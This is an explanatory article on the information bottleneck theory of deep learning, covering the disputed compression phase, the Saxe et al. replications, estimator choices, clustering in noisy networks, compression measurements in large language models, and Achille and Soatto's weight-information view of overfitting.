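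Binning remains common because it is fast. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) use it to measure information throughout training because the alternatives would have been too slow and too unstable in wide layers. They use the estimates to follow trends and do not rely on the exact values. Geiger warns that results from different estimators are not comparable, so two studies that seem to disagree about compression may have measured different things.

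### Clusters

Goldfeld and colleagues proposed that the binned values measure how tightly a layer's activations cluster. They demonstrated the link with a single noisy tanh unit and four inputs: −3, −1 and 1 with one label, and 3 with the other. The weight starts at 0, where all four outputs overlap and I(X;T) is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart and I(X;T) rises towards 2 bits, the maximum for four inputs. Then the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 gather near the lower limit of tanh, where the noise makes them indistinguishable. That leaves one group of three inputs and one group of a single input, so I(X;T) falls to about 0.8 bits. In larger noisy networks, the binned entropy rose and fell along with the estimated I(X;T), and both followed the clustering.

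On this reading, the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted was a real change in the network, in which activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together. The information plane is still useful as a picture of that geometry, as Geiger argues. But the theory loses much of its appeal. The values no longer provide a common scale for comparing different networks. The argument that fewer cells leave fewer labels to learn is also no longer convincing, because the next layer still receives different activations for two examples that share a bin.

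Geiger adds that the measured information can fall for two reasons. The activations may form tighter clusters, or they may all shrink together, as in the rescaling example, which has no effect on the network's predictions. Comparing the distances within classes to the distances between classes distinguishes the two, because uniform shrinking leaves the ratio unchanged. Goldfeld and colleagues measured these distances in their MNIST network and found that the classes had begun to separate in the last two layers after a single epoch, although the binned values for whole layers had not shown this. The ratio can still mislead, because it changes if some units shrink more than others, and the next layer of a ReLU network can compensate for that too.

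## What happened when the experiment was repeated with other activations and without random batches?

Andrew Saxe, an early doubter of the theory, tested it with six colleagues in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 and in a journal the following year. They examined three claims: that networks go through a fitting phase and then a compression phase, that compression explains why they generalise, and that the randomness of SGD causes the compression. They concluded that none of the three holds in general.

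A first run of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own code, with the original 4,096 patterns and 30 bins, reproduced the same two phases. The dispute is therefore about what causes the compression and whether other networks show it too.

### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Tanh flattens near −1 and 1. ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, where it gives zero, and has no upper limit, so bins between −1 and 1 would miss much of its range. Saxe and colleagues therefore trained the ReLU network first, found the largest activation reached during training, and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins.

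Measured this way, I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer compressed, and its two units used the sigmoid function, which is S-shaped like tanh but runs from 0 to 1. Both the tanh and the ReLU network predicted the test patterns well.

The result was similar on MNIST. The network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units, and 10 outputs. Saxe and colleagues estimated the information with the kernel method on the 10,000 test images. The tanh layers compressed, but in the ReLU network, again, only the output layer did. Because the calculation took a lot of computation, they did only one training run on MNIST, compared with 50 for some of their measurements on the small task.

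Two less common functions were also tried on the small task. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), flattens at both ends like tanh but more slowly, and its layers compressed modestly. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smoothed ReLU, and its layers did not compress. Nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information also showed compression in several tanh layers but in none of the ReLU layers. In all these measurements, compression appeared only with functions that flatten at both ends.

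### Why a tanh unit appears to compress

Saxe and colleagues explained this with a model that has one hidden unit. The input X is Gaussian with variance 1, the unit computes tanh(wX), and T is the number of the bin that contains the result. I(X;T) is then the entropy of T. With bins 1/15 wide, as in the original experiment, and the same width for ReLU, this gives the following values in bits.

| Weight w | tanh unit | ReLU unit |
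|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

When the weight w is small, the tanh activations stay near zero and occupy only a few bins in the middle. At w = 1 they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and the information is close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. At w = 10, about 87% of the inputs land in the two end bins, and at w = 100 about 99% do. In the limit of large w, T depends only on the sign of X, so the information is 1 bit.

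For ReLU, the negative half of the inputs always gives zero. The positive half spreads over more bins as the weight w grows, so the information keeps rising, by about 1.7 bits for each tenfold increase in w.

Training tends to increase a tanh network's weights. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function, and it needs larger weights to fit a more complicated rule. Saxe and colleagues found that the weights grew in all their networks. In the tanh network, the activations of the last three layers eventually concentrated in the top and bottom bins, and the measured information falls when this happens.

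This also suggests another reason why training slows down during the compression phase. The slope of tanh is 1 when the weighted sum is 0 and only about 0.01 when it is 3. The gradient for the weights feeding a unit is proportional to this slope, so these weights change very slowly when the unit's output is near −1 or 1.

The ReLU curves depend on the measurement too. Suppose the largest activation during training is 10, so each of the 100 bins is 0.1 wide. Early on, activations between 0 and 0.3 fill three bins, and later ones fill up to 100. The measured information can therefore rise because the activations get larger, even if the network tells the inputs apart no better. Chelombiev and colleagues used bins that adapt to the layer's current activations and reported compression with ReLU as well, according to *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory* (2018).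 Fixed bins thus partly explain why Saxe and colleagues found no compression with ReLU, and also why compression appears in tanh networks.

### Compression and generalisation come apart

A layer could also compress in ways that don't show up in a single unit. It might discard some directions of the input, or its units might duplicate one another. Saxe and colleagues looked for these effects in linear networks, whose units output their weighted sums unchanged. These networks are simple enough that one can calculate the information exactly, assuming a certain amount of noise.

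One linear network, the teacher, generated the data by multiplying 100 Gaussian inputs by random weights and adding noise as strong as the signal. A second network, the student, had one hidden layer of 100 units and learned from 100 of the teacher's examples. To calculate I(X;T), Saxe and colleagues assumed that each hidden unit had Gaussian noise with variance 1, so I(X;T) could fall only if the signal shrank in some direction of the layer.

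The student showed no compression, yet it generalised well and hardly overfitted. I(X;T) followed a similar path in another linear student, but that one overfitted substantially. Saxe and colleagues attribute the overfitting to having as many examples as inputs, which is the worst case for linear networks. But they report that the first student also had 100 inputs and 100 examples, so it isn't clear what made the difference. The second student used random batches of five examples, while the first used the full training set at every step.

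They also trained the original tanh network on 30% of the patterns (about 1,230). It overfitted modestly, but its layers still compressed substantially. Together with the earlier networks, this gives examples of networks that overfit and networks that don't, with and without compression in each case.

| Network | Compressed? | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, original task | Yes | Good |
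| tanh, 30% of the patterns | Yes | Modest overfitting |
| ReLU, original task | Only in the output layer | Good |
| Linear, first student | No | Good |
| Linear, second student | No | Substantial overfitting |

So a network can generalise without measured compression in its hidden layers, and compression does not protect it from overfitting. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already seen networks compress and overfit when they trained on 5% of the patterns, and took this to mean that compression needs enough data to be useful. The results of Saxe and colleagues are compatible with that interpretation. They did not change the amount of compression while holding everything else fixed, which would test more directly whether compression helps.

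The linear task also had no irrelevant input for the student to discard, because all inputs had the same variance and the teacher used all of them. Saxe and colleagues acknowledged that real tasks may differ, for example if the inputs that vary most are also the ones that matter most.

### When part of the input is irrelevant

If some inputs are pure noise, a network has to ignore them to predict well. Saxe and colleagues tested this with a teacher network that used only 30 of its 100 inputs. They tracked how much information the student network's hidden layer held about the 30 relevant inputs and about the 70 irrelevant ones.

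Information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly. Information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell, but the total did not fall. This can happen even in a single noisy unit, T = aR + bN + Z, where R is a relevant input, N is an irrelevant one and Z is noise, all Gaussian with variance 1. With a = b = 1, T carries 0.79 bits about the two inputs together and 0.29 bits about N alone. If training raises a to 3 and lowers b to 0.5, the total rises to 1.68 bits and the information about N drops to 0.02 bits.

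This supports part of the original idea, because the network did come to hold less information about the irrelevant inputs. But it lost that information while it was fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards. The information plane shows only the total, I(X;T), so someone looking at it would conclude that the network had discarded nothing.

### Training without random batches

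Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the random movement of the weights under SGD. Saxe and colleagues argued that random weights do not imply uncertainty about the input. They also tested the claim by training with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples to compute every step. Nothing in this procedure is random once the starting weights are set, so the weights cannot diffuse.

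The tanh networks compressed about as much with full-batch gradient descent as with SGD. The ReLU networks did not compress under either method, and the linear networks behaved similarly under both. The randomness of SGD is therefore not needed for the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed.

The remaining evidence for their mechanism was the change from drift to diffusion, when the average gradient becomes small compared with the spread of the gradients. Saxe and colleagues found this change in every network they examined, including the ReLU and linear networks that did not compress. It happens because training reaches a minimum of the loss. For example, suppose a model predicts wx and has two training examples, both with x = 1, whose values are y = 1 and y = 3. For the squared error ½(w − y)², the gradients are w − 1 and w − 3. At w = 0 they are −1 and −3, with an average of −2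 and a spread of 1. At w = 2, which minimises the average loss, they are 1 and −1. The average is now zero, but the spread is still 1, because the two examples are fitted best by different weights.

To isolate the effect, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its weight grew during training, so its measured information could only rise. The gradient still went through the same two phases, both with SGD and with full batches. They also noted that earlier optimisation researchers had described two such phases, sometimes as search and convergence, without linking them to compression.

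Saturation could also explain why the start of compression and the change in the gradient shifted together when Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby varied the batch size. In a tanh network, the weights may become large enough to saturate the units around the time the training error levels off.

### The reply on OpenReview

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded to Saxe and colleagues on OpenReview, the website where ICLR publishes its reviews and anyone can comment on submissions. In a post titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", they accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues took further measurements with the kernel and nearest-neighbour methods and still did not find the two phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the exchange in *Information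 Bottleneck*.

Noshad and colleagues later contested Saxe and colleagues' ReLU example too. They measured it with their own method, based on dependency graphs, and saw both phases. This result weakens any general claim that ReLU networks do not compress. In their closing discussion, Saxe and colleagues say only that functions like ReLU "do not always compress", which is milder than their abstract.

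The choice of estimator does not explain the whole disagreement, although some researchers thought it did. *Understanding Autoencoders with Information Theoretic Concepts* (2018) contrasts the 30 bins of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby with the kernel and nearest-neighbour methods of their critics, and warns that the latter can distort the values. But Saxe and colleagues had also used bins on the original task, and still found no compression with ReLU. They argued that better estimators would not settle the matter, because the result depends first on the assumed noise or bin width. In the linear networks they calculated the information exactly for the assumed noise, so estimation error cannot explain the lack of compression there.

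In *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference*, Herwana and Kadian (2022) also found both phases in a ReLU network. They trained it on MNIST with an objective that penalises information about the input. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so their result is weak evidence about it.

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to choose bins by training networks that round each activation to one of a small number of values before passing it to the next layer. Because the rounding is part of the network, they could compute the information exactly. On the original task, all layers went through a fitting phase, and the output layer compressed in every experiment. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, but the earlier ones did not. With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed.

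These results partly support each side. Compression also occurs when the network itself rounds its activations, so it is not just an artefact of binning them in the analysis. But it was limited to one hidden layer even with tanh, and larger networks of this kind did not compress because their wide layers lost no information. These networks also differ from the ones in the original dispute, where each layer passes unrounded activations to the next.

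The measurement problem remains open for ordinary ReLU networks. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) states that the biases of the usual estimators often outweigh the signal in deep networks, and proposes a measure that needs no bin width. It groups inputs into regions according to which units are on or off, then measures how well the region predicts the label. This measures information about Y, not I(X;T), so it cannot show whether a layer compresses its input. In large networks, nearly every example can end up in its own region. The measure then reaches its maximum whether or not the network has learned anything, unless similar regions are merged.

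### What the reply left standing

The reply on OpenReview was mainly about ReLU and the estimation of information. Neither point affects the comparison between full-batch training and SGD in tanh networks, where compression occurred with both. A better estimator might change the amount of compression in each case, but it would support the diffusion argument only if it found compression with SGD and none with full batches. The claim that SGD noise causes compression is therefore the weakest of the three.

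The repeated experiments weakened the claim about generalisation less. By 2018 Tishby and his colleagues accepted that networks can generalise without apparent compression of their layers. But the experiments by Saxe and colleagues do not rule out that compression helps some networks generalise.

Saxe and colleagues also limited their criticism to one way of applying the bottleneck to ordinary deterministic networks. They thought the principle could still be useful for designing training objectives, especially for networks with built-in noise or rounding. They noted that Achille and Soatto may avoid the problem of infinite information by treating the trained weights as the random variable.

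## When do networks compress, and do large models do it?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby ended their 2017 paper by asking whether their findings would hold for larger networks and real-world problems. If so, they wrote, compression could explain the success of deep learning. Many teams have since measured I(X;T) during training in other networks, and only some saw it fall.

Geiger compared 20 of these studies. Six reported compression, five reported none, and nine had mixed results. Saxe and colleagues had found compression only with activation functions that flatten at both ends, but the type of activation function does not predict which of the 20 studies found compression. Yu and colleagues found none in a small image network with sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends. Jónsson and colleagues found it in VGG16, a 16-layer image network with ReLU units. The two teams used different estimators,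 which might explain the difference.

### What happens inside a layer

The clearest evidence about the cause comes from the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues. One was a version of the original tanh network with noise of standard deviation 0.005, which classified 97% of the test patterns correctly.

The information in the deeper layers rose and then fell, much as in 2017. The last hidden layer has three units, so each input can be plotted as a point in a cube. Early in training the points spread out and the information grew. From about epoch 80 they gathered into clusters, mostly of a single class, and the information dropped. Later the tanh units pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube, and the information dropped further.

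To test whether saturation caused this, Goldfeld and colleagues retrained the network with a penalty that keeps each layer's weight matrix close to orthonormal. This limits how much the weights can grow, so few units reach the flat ends of tanh. The clusters did not form, and the compression disappeared except for small fluctuations at the start. The network still classified 98% of the test patterns correctly.

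Clusters can also form without saturation. A linear version of the network also compressed, although its units have no flat regions. Its layers get progressively narrower, which can bring points together. For example, a unit that adds two inputs gives the same output for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The linear network reached only 89% accuracy.

With ReLU, I(X;T) stayed roughly constant, because the activations that gathered at zero offset those that spread out along the positive side. Goldfeld and colleagues also constructed a small example in which leaky ReLU does compress, even though the function is never flat. The inputs are the numbers 1 to 8, and the first unit learns to place 5, 6, 7 and 8 where the slope is only a tenth as steep. Their outputs end up so close together that the noise hides the differences.

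Points can also cluster without much drop in I(X;T). When the noise was larger, the tanh units still saturated and the points still clustered, but I(X;T) hardly fell. Points of the same class already overlapped before they moved closer together, so there was little information left to lose.

In their larger MNIST network, whose layers were too wide for binning to show any change, Goldfeld and colleagues measured single units instead. In the third layer, the binned entropy of a typical unit fell throughout the 128 epochs, by at least 0.002 nats per epoch on average, or about 0.26 nats (0.4 bits) in total. Most units were therefore grouping their inputs more coarsely.

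### Activation functions, starting weights and weight decay

Saxe and colleagues used the same bins for a ReLU network throughout training. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, showed why this can hide compression. In their ReLU networks, the largest activation differed by up to a factor of 100 between layers and epochs, so with one fixed range, all of a layer's activations could land in the lowest bin.

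They therefore chose new bins for every layer at every epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. If all the activations in a layer halve, the bin edges halve too, so the measured information stays the same and the layer no longer appears to compress. They also adapted the kernel method, assuming more noise in layers with larger activations, and got similar results.

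Chelombiev and colleagues trained networks of the original size on the original task, using 50 random sets of starting weights for each activation function. The results for ReLU depended on the starting weights. In some networks, the hidden layers compressed first and fitted the labels afterwards, the reverse of the order reported in 2017. In others, the layers only gained information, or I(X;T) barely changed. These differences mostly cancelled out when averaged over the 50 networks.

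Networks did compress on average with some other activation functions that have no upper limit: ELU and Swish, which are smooth alternatives to ReLU, and softplus shifted down to give zero at zero. Those with tanh compressed the most, so its flat ends make compression stronger and more reliable, but compression can happen without them.

Weight decay had a more consistent effect. When Chelombiev and colleagues added it to the ReLU networks, I(X;T) fell late in training, even with the smallest penalty they tried. With larger penalties, all the layers moved towards a single point in the information plane. Because the bins adapt to the size of the activations, uniform shrinking of a layer's activations cannot explain the fall in I(X;T). However, the networks were tiny, which Chelombiev and colleagues suggested might explain the strong dependence on starting weights.

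### Wide layers

Larger networks raise a different problem, because coarse bins may ignore differences that a network needs. The clearest evidence comes from the networks that Lorenzen and colleagues trained with rounded activations, since their I(X;T) can be computed exactly. On the original task, they used 8 bits per activation, or 256 values. With only 4 bits, or 16 values, more layers lost information and the plots looked like those from binning, but the network fitted the data less well.

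They then trained a network on MNIST with ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. The layers first gained information, and small compression phases appeared around epoch 1,500. The two-unit layer has 65,536 possible states, with 256 values per unit. MNIST has 70,000 images, so the layer cannot give every image its own state. It also limited accuracy to about 90%.

The wider networks, whose hidden layers lost no information, exceeded 95% accuracy. One of them was convolutional, so it applied the same small filters across the whole image. In these experiments, exact I(X;T) fell only in layers too narrow for good accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that practical networks strictly discard information about their training images, although their activations may still cluster.

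Some reports of no compression in larger networks are weaker evidence than they seem. Li and Liu (2019), in *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks with tanh on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They used 10,000 images and wide bins, about three per unit. The estimated information in every hidden layer stayed at log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, which is the maximum for 10,000 images. The information in the output layer rose and then levelled off.

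Li and Liu concluded that compression is not a universal part of deep learning. But one of their layers had 500 units, and in a layer that wide, binning gives almost every image its own combination of bins even when the activations cluster. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the activations clustered.

Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, tried to avoid the problem by reducing the data to a few numbers before measuring information. They trained a separate autoencoder to summarise each MNIST image in four numbers from which it could approximately rebuild the image. They also reduced each layer's activations to four numbers by keeping the four directions in which the activations varied most. Then they estimated the information between the two summaries with a nearest-neighbour method. They added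 small random noise after every layer to keep the true information finite.

They first tested the procedure on artificial images of rectangles and blurred spots, for which they knew the correct answer, and it performed well. In the MNIST network, which had three convolutional and two fully connected layers with leaky ReLU, the information about the input rose and fell several times. The number of phases seemed to differ between layers, and there was no clear large-scale compression. The first fall came when the loss started to drop faster, whereas in the 2017 experiment compression began once the training error had become small.

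However, Butakov and colleagues proved that summarising data in this way can lose any amount of information, because the directions in which the data vary most are not always the informative ones. If a layer responds only to a faint detail of the input, a summary that keeps only the strongest variation will omit that detail, and the estimated information will be zero. MNIST images vary in roughly 12 or 13 independent ways, so a summary of four numbers covers only the main features.

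### Replacing I(X;T)

Westphal and colleagues recently proposed a generalised bottleneck that uses synergy, the information that several inputs give together but not separately. For example, if an output is 1 when two random bits differ and 0 when they match, neither bit alone gives any information about the output, but the two together determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit.

For each input feature, their replacement for I(X;T) adds the information that the feature alone gives about the output to the information that all the other features give together. It then averages these sums over the features and halves the result. The output variable in this calculation gives extra weight to cases where the prediction and the label go together. For the two random bits the result is 0, and if the output just copies the first bit, the result is 0.5 bits. I(X;T) at the output is 1 bit in both cases.

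On the original task, Westphal and colleagues found that the new measure fell during training with all five activation functions, including ReLU, whereas the binned I(X;T) of the last layer fell only with tanh. The new measure also fell when networks learned addition, multiplication and three other simple functions, and in ResNets of 20 to 110 layers trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. ResNets are image networks with shortcuts that let a signal skip layers. Before measuring the ResNets, the researchers reduced each photograph from 3,072 numbers to 50.

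Their results for language were less regular. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model already trained on general text, to sort news headlines by topic, and both measures followed very different paths from one run to another. The paths were more consistent when they first trained BERT on random labels for three epochs to remove what it had already learned.

These experiments don't show that ReLU networks compress in the 2017 sense. A fall in the new measure means the output depends less on the information in separate parts of the input. This could happen even if the hidden layers kept all the information about the input. Westphal and colleagues proved that their objective is never smaller than the ordinary bottleneck objective when training accuracy is perfect, but this doesn't imply that I(X;T) falls when the new measure does. They also rescaled each plot to run from 0 to 1, so the plots don't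 show how large the falls were.

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) separately examined each layer of nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They sampled the small patches that each layer reads and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output. Their score, R², is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 when the decoder does no better than always guessing the average patch.

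Excluding layers whose filters cover only one position, R² fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last in seven of the nine networks. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose to 0.79 in the last layer. The best predictor of R² was the number of directions the incoming patches actually vary in, compared with the number of outputs. Layer size alone did not determine R², since four layers of ResNet50 each turn 1,152 numbers into 128 but had values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.

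A layer can lose information because of its shape alone, so Spiridonov and colleagues also measured the same layers with random weights. The difference between trained and random scores varied across architectures, whereas one would expect trained weights to score consistently lower if training generally compressed layers.

They also copied single properties of the trained weights onto the random ones. Copying the directions that the trained weights respond to made patches easier to reconstruct in 11 of 13 networks. (The 13 include four that they trained themselves on smaller images.) Copying the relative strength of the responses, or how often the units are active, tended to make patches harder to reconstruct. Training therefore seems to have both effects, and which one is larger depends on the network.

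This experiment is only indirect evidence about the 2017 claim. The networks had finished training, so the scores can't show whether training included a compression phase. Each score also concerns a layer's input, not the original image. Spiridonov and colleagues note that R² is not Shannon information, because it depends on the decoder and gives more weight to high-variance directions.

### Language models

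A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. It does this on a huge collection of text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for compression during pretraining, mainly in the OLMo2 models, which have 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The developers of OLMo2 publish copies of the models saved at many points in training.

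The 2017 method would be impractical for models of this size. For a single text of 512 tokens, the largest model computes 512 × 5,120 × 64, or about 168 million, activations. With 50 bins, the calculation would need about 50 times the memory that the activations take up. Conklin and colleagues used a cheaper method called the soft-entropy estimator:

1. Take the list of numbers that a layer computes for each token and rescale it to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
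2. Choose 100 random directions as reference points, and keep them fixed.
3. For each token, turn its closeness to the 100 reference points into 100 probabilities that add up to 1. Nearer points get higher probabilities.
4. Average these probabilities over all the tokens and compute the entropy of the result. Divide it by the maximum, log 100, to get a number between 0 and 1.
5. Do the same for each group of tokens with the same label, such as all occurrences of one word, and average the results over the groups.
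6. Subtract the average in step 5 from the entropy in step 4. This gives the information about the label, which they average over all the layers.

Suppose there are two reference points and two equally common words. The first word gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gets 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy within each word is 0.47 bits, so the information about the word is 0.53 bits. If training moves the two words closer together, to 0.6 and 0.4 for the first and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, the information drops to 0.03 bits. The estimate therefore falls when different words point in more similar directions, which resembles the clustering in small networks.

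Conklin and colleagues defined X as the current token alone, or the last two, three or four tokens, and Y as the same number of tokens that follow. Ideally, X would be all the text the model has read so far, but most long passages occur only once, so each would form a group of its own. The team computed the estimates from 10,000 samples of C4, a large collection of web pages.

### Two phases in pretraining

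In the 7-billion-parameter model, the information about the following tokens increased first, and then the information about the input slowly decreased for most of pretraining. The decrease began when the loss started to level off, as in the 2017 account. The same pattern appeared for all four definitions of X and on two other collections of text. Using 50 reference points instead of 100 changed the values but not the pattern.

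The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase, but then moved back and forth and drifted slowly away from the theoretical limit that the larger models approached. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs to be a certain size to compress data of a given complexity.

The Pythia models, which were trained on only about 7.5% as much text, complicate this explanation. The model with 1.4 billion parameters showed both phases, but the one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues consider the larger model undertrained. If they are right, larger models need more text before they start to compress.

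When the input X was a single token, the layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model lost information about X but kept their information about the following text. When X was three or four tokens, they lost information about both. Conklin and colleagues think this happens because the text before and after any point comes from the same source, so it is difficult to compress one without the other. In the classification tasks of the earlier experiments, the input and the label are very different kinds of thing.

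### Is it the same quantity?

The formula is the same as in 2017, but the variables in it are different.

| | 2017 experiment | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Input X | The whole input | The last one to four tokens |
| Target Y | A label of 0 or 1 | The next one to four tokens |
| Representation | One layer at a time | Average over all layers |
| How activations become discrete | 30 bins for each unit | 100 reference points for each layer |
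| Does the size of activations count? | Yes | No, only their direction |
| Largest possible value | 12 bits | 6.6 bits per layer, rescaled to 1 |

The estimate's low maximum is an advantage in wide layers. Telling apart the five million or so tokens in the sample would take about 22 bits, far more than 100 reference points can express, so the estimate doesn't get stuck at that value, as binning does. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the estimate. But it describes the layer's geometry only roughly, and a fall in the estimate does not show that the layer has lost information in the strict sense.

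The definition of X matters even more. In the 2017 experiments the input determined the activations, so H(T|X) was zero. In a language model, the activations for a word also depend on the text before it, so H(T|X) can be above zero if X is the word alone. Suppose that early in training a layer represents the word "bank" in the same way everywhere, and later represents it differently in texts about rivers and texts about money. The activations for "bank" become more spread out, which raises H(T|X) and can lower the measured I(X;T), even though the layer now holds more information about the text.

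Some results fit this interpretation. Conklin and colleagues found that in the larger OLMo2 models, a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the few tokens before it. Information about the last four tokens fell during training too, but this measurement has the same problem, because the activations also depend on everything before those four tokens. The word "forgetting" in the paper's title may therefore be too strong.

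Their claim that pretraining approaches optimal compression has a similar difficulty. They take the limit to be the line where I(T;Y) equals I(X;T), and call the ratio of the two the model's optimality. The data processing inequality guarantees this limit if X is everything the model has read, but not if X is only the current token. After "the United States of", for example, a model has much more information about the next word than "of" alone provides. I(T;Y) could then exceed I(X;T), so a ratio close to 1 does not prove that a model is close to the best possible trade-off.

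### Benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared their measurements with the scores of 47 openly available models on six benchmarks of science, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. Models with less information about the current token tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.38. Information about the next token was not clearly related to score (0.08). The ratio of the two had a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in the models' ranking.

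The ratio did not predict how well a model follows precise instructions, such as a required word count (correlation 0.07). The strongest predictor in the study, with an overall correlation of 0.76, was how well a model's activations distinguish answers that human raters preferred from answers they rejected. This measures information that the model keeps rather than how much it compresses.

These correlations do not show that compression improves the scores. Larger models usually score higher, and in the OLMo2 family they also compressed more. Conklin and colleagues also reported correlations adjusted for parameter count, but the models still differ in their data and post-training. Benchmark scores measure ability, not the generalisation gap that the 2017 theory was meant to explain.

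The table lists the conditions in these experiments and whether compression appeared.

| Condition | Measure | Compression? |
|---|---|---|
| Small tanh network with real noise | I(X;T) | Yes, as clusters form |
| The same, with nearly orthonormal weights | I(X;T) | No |
| Small linear network with real noise | I(X;T) | Yes |
| Small ReLU network with real noise | I(X;T) | Almost none |
| Small ReLU networks, 50 sets of starting weights | Adaptive bins | In some networks, but not on average |
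| Small networks with ELU, Swish or shifted softplus | Adaptive bins | Yes, on average |
| Small ReLU networks with weight decay | Adaptive bins | Yes, late in training |
| Small tanh network with 8-bit activations | Exact I(X;T) | In the last hidden layer and the output |
| Small ReLU network with 8-bit activations | Exact I(X;T) | Only in the output layer |
| MNIST network narrowing to 2 units, 8-bit | Exact I(X;T) | Small phases |
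| Wider MNIST networks, 8-bit | Exact I(X;T) | No, hidden layers at the maximum |
| Convolutional tanh networks | Fixed bins | No, hidden layers at the maximum |
| Convolutional MNIST network with real noise | Information between four-number summaries | Several short phases, no large one |
| Small networks with five activation functions; ResNets | Synergy-based measure | Yes |
| Nine trained ImageNet networks | Reconstruction of each layer's input | Usually harder in deeper layers; effect of training varies |
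| OLMo2, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Soft entropy | Yes |
| OLMo2, 1 billion parameters | Soft entropy | No lasting compression |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Soft entropy | Yes |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Soft entropy | No, still gaining information |

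## What did Achille and Soatto show about information in the weights?

Achille and Soatto propose measuring a network's complexity by I(W;D), the information in its weights, rather than by the number of weights. The number of weights is a poor guide to overfitting because, as Zhang and colleagues showed, the same network can fit both true and random labels. The disputes over compression concern a different quantity, I(X;T), the information in the activations, whose value depends on a choice of bins or noise.

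### Four parts of the training loss

Let θ stand for the true but unknown relationship between inputs and labels, and let x and y be all the inputs and all the labels in the training set. Achille and Soatto split the cross-entropy loss, added up over the training set, into four parts:

loss = H(y|x,θ) + I(θ;y|x,W) + KL − I(y;W|x,θ)

- The intrinsic error, H(y|x,θ), is the uncertainty about the labels that remains for someone who knows θ, for example because some images are ambiguous.
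- The sufficiency term, I(θ;y|x,W), is what the labels reveal about θ that the weights do not yet contain.
- The efficiency term, KL, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the best predictions that the information in the weights would allow and the predictions that the network makes.
- The overfitting term, I(y;W|x,θ), is what the weights hold about the training labels beyond anything θ explains. It is the only term with a minus sign.

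By definition, the cross-entropy is H(y|x,W) plus the KL term. The uncertainty about y given x, θ and the weights is H(y|x,θ,W). Not knowing θ raises this by the sufficiency term, to H(y|x,W). Not knowing the weights instead raises it by the overfitting term, to H(y|x,θ). So H(y|x,W) equals H(y|x,θ) plus the sufficiency term minus the overfitting term.

With 50,000 images in ten equally common classes, each random label carries ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, so all the random labels together carry about 115,000 nats. The table is calculated on the assumption that the images fully determine the true labels.

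| Part of the loss (nats) | True labels, rule learned | Random labels, nothing learned | Random labels, all memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic error | 0 | 115,000 | 115,000 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overfitting | 0 | 0 | −115,000 |
| Total loss | 0 | 115,000 | 0 |

The network that learned the rule and the one that memorised random labels both reach a training loss of 0, but only the first can classify new images. Training on the cross-entropy alone therefore does not favour learning the rule over memorising the labels.

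### Adding the information back

If the loss included the overfitting term with a plus sign, the two would cancel and memorising would bring no benefit. But nobody can compute that term without knowing θ. Achille and Soatto replace it with a larger quantity, I(W;D), and minimise

cross-entropy + β I(W;D).

This penalises more than memorisation, because I(W;D) also includes what the weights have learned about θ. But information about θ cannot exceed H(θ), however many examples there are, whereas the information needed to memorise labels grows in proportion to their number. With enough data, a suitable β should therefore discourage memorising without preventing the network from learning the rule. The formula has the same form as their bottleneck objective, H(Y|T) + βI(X;T), with the weights in place of the activations and the training set in place of the input.

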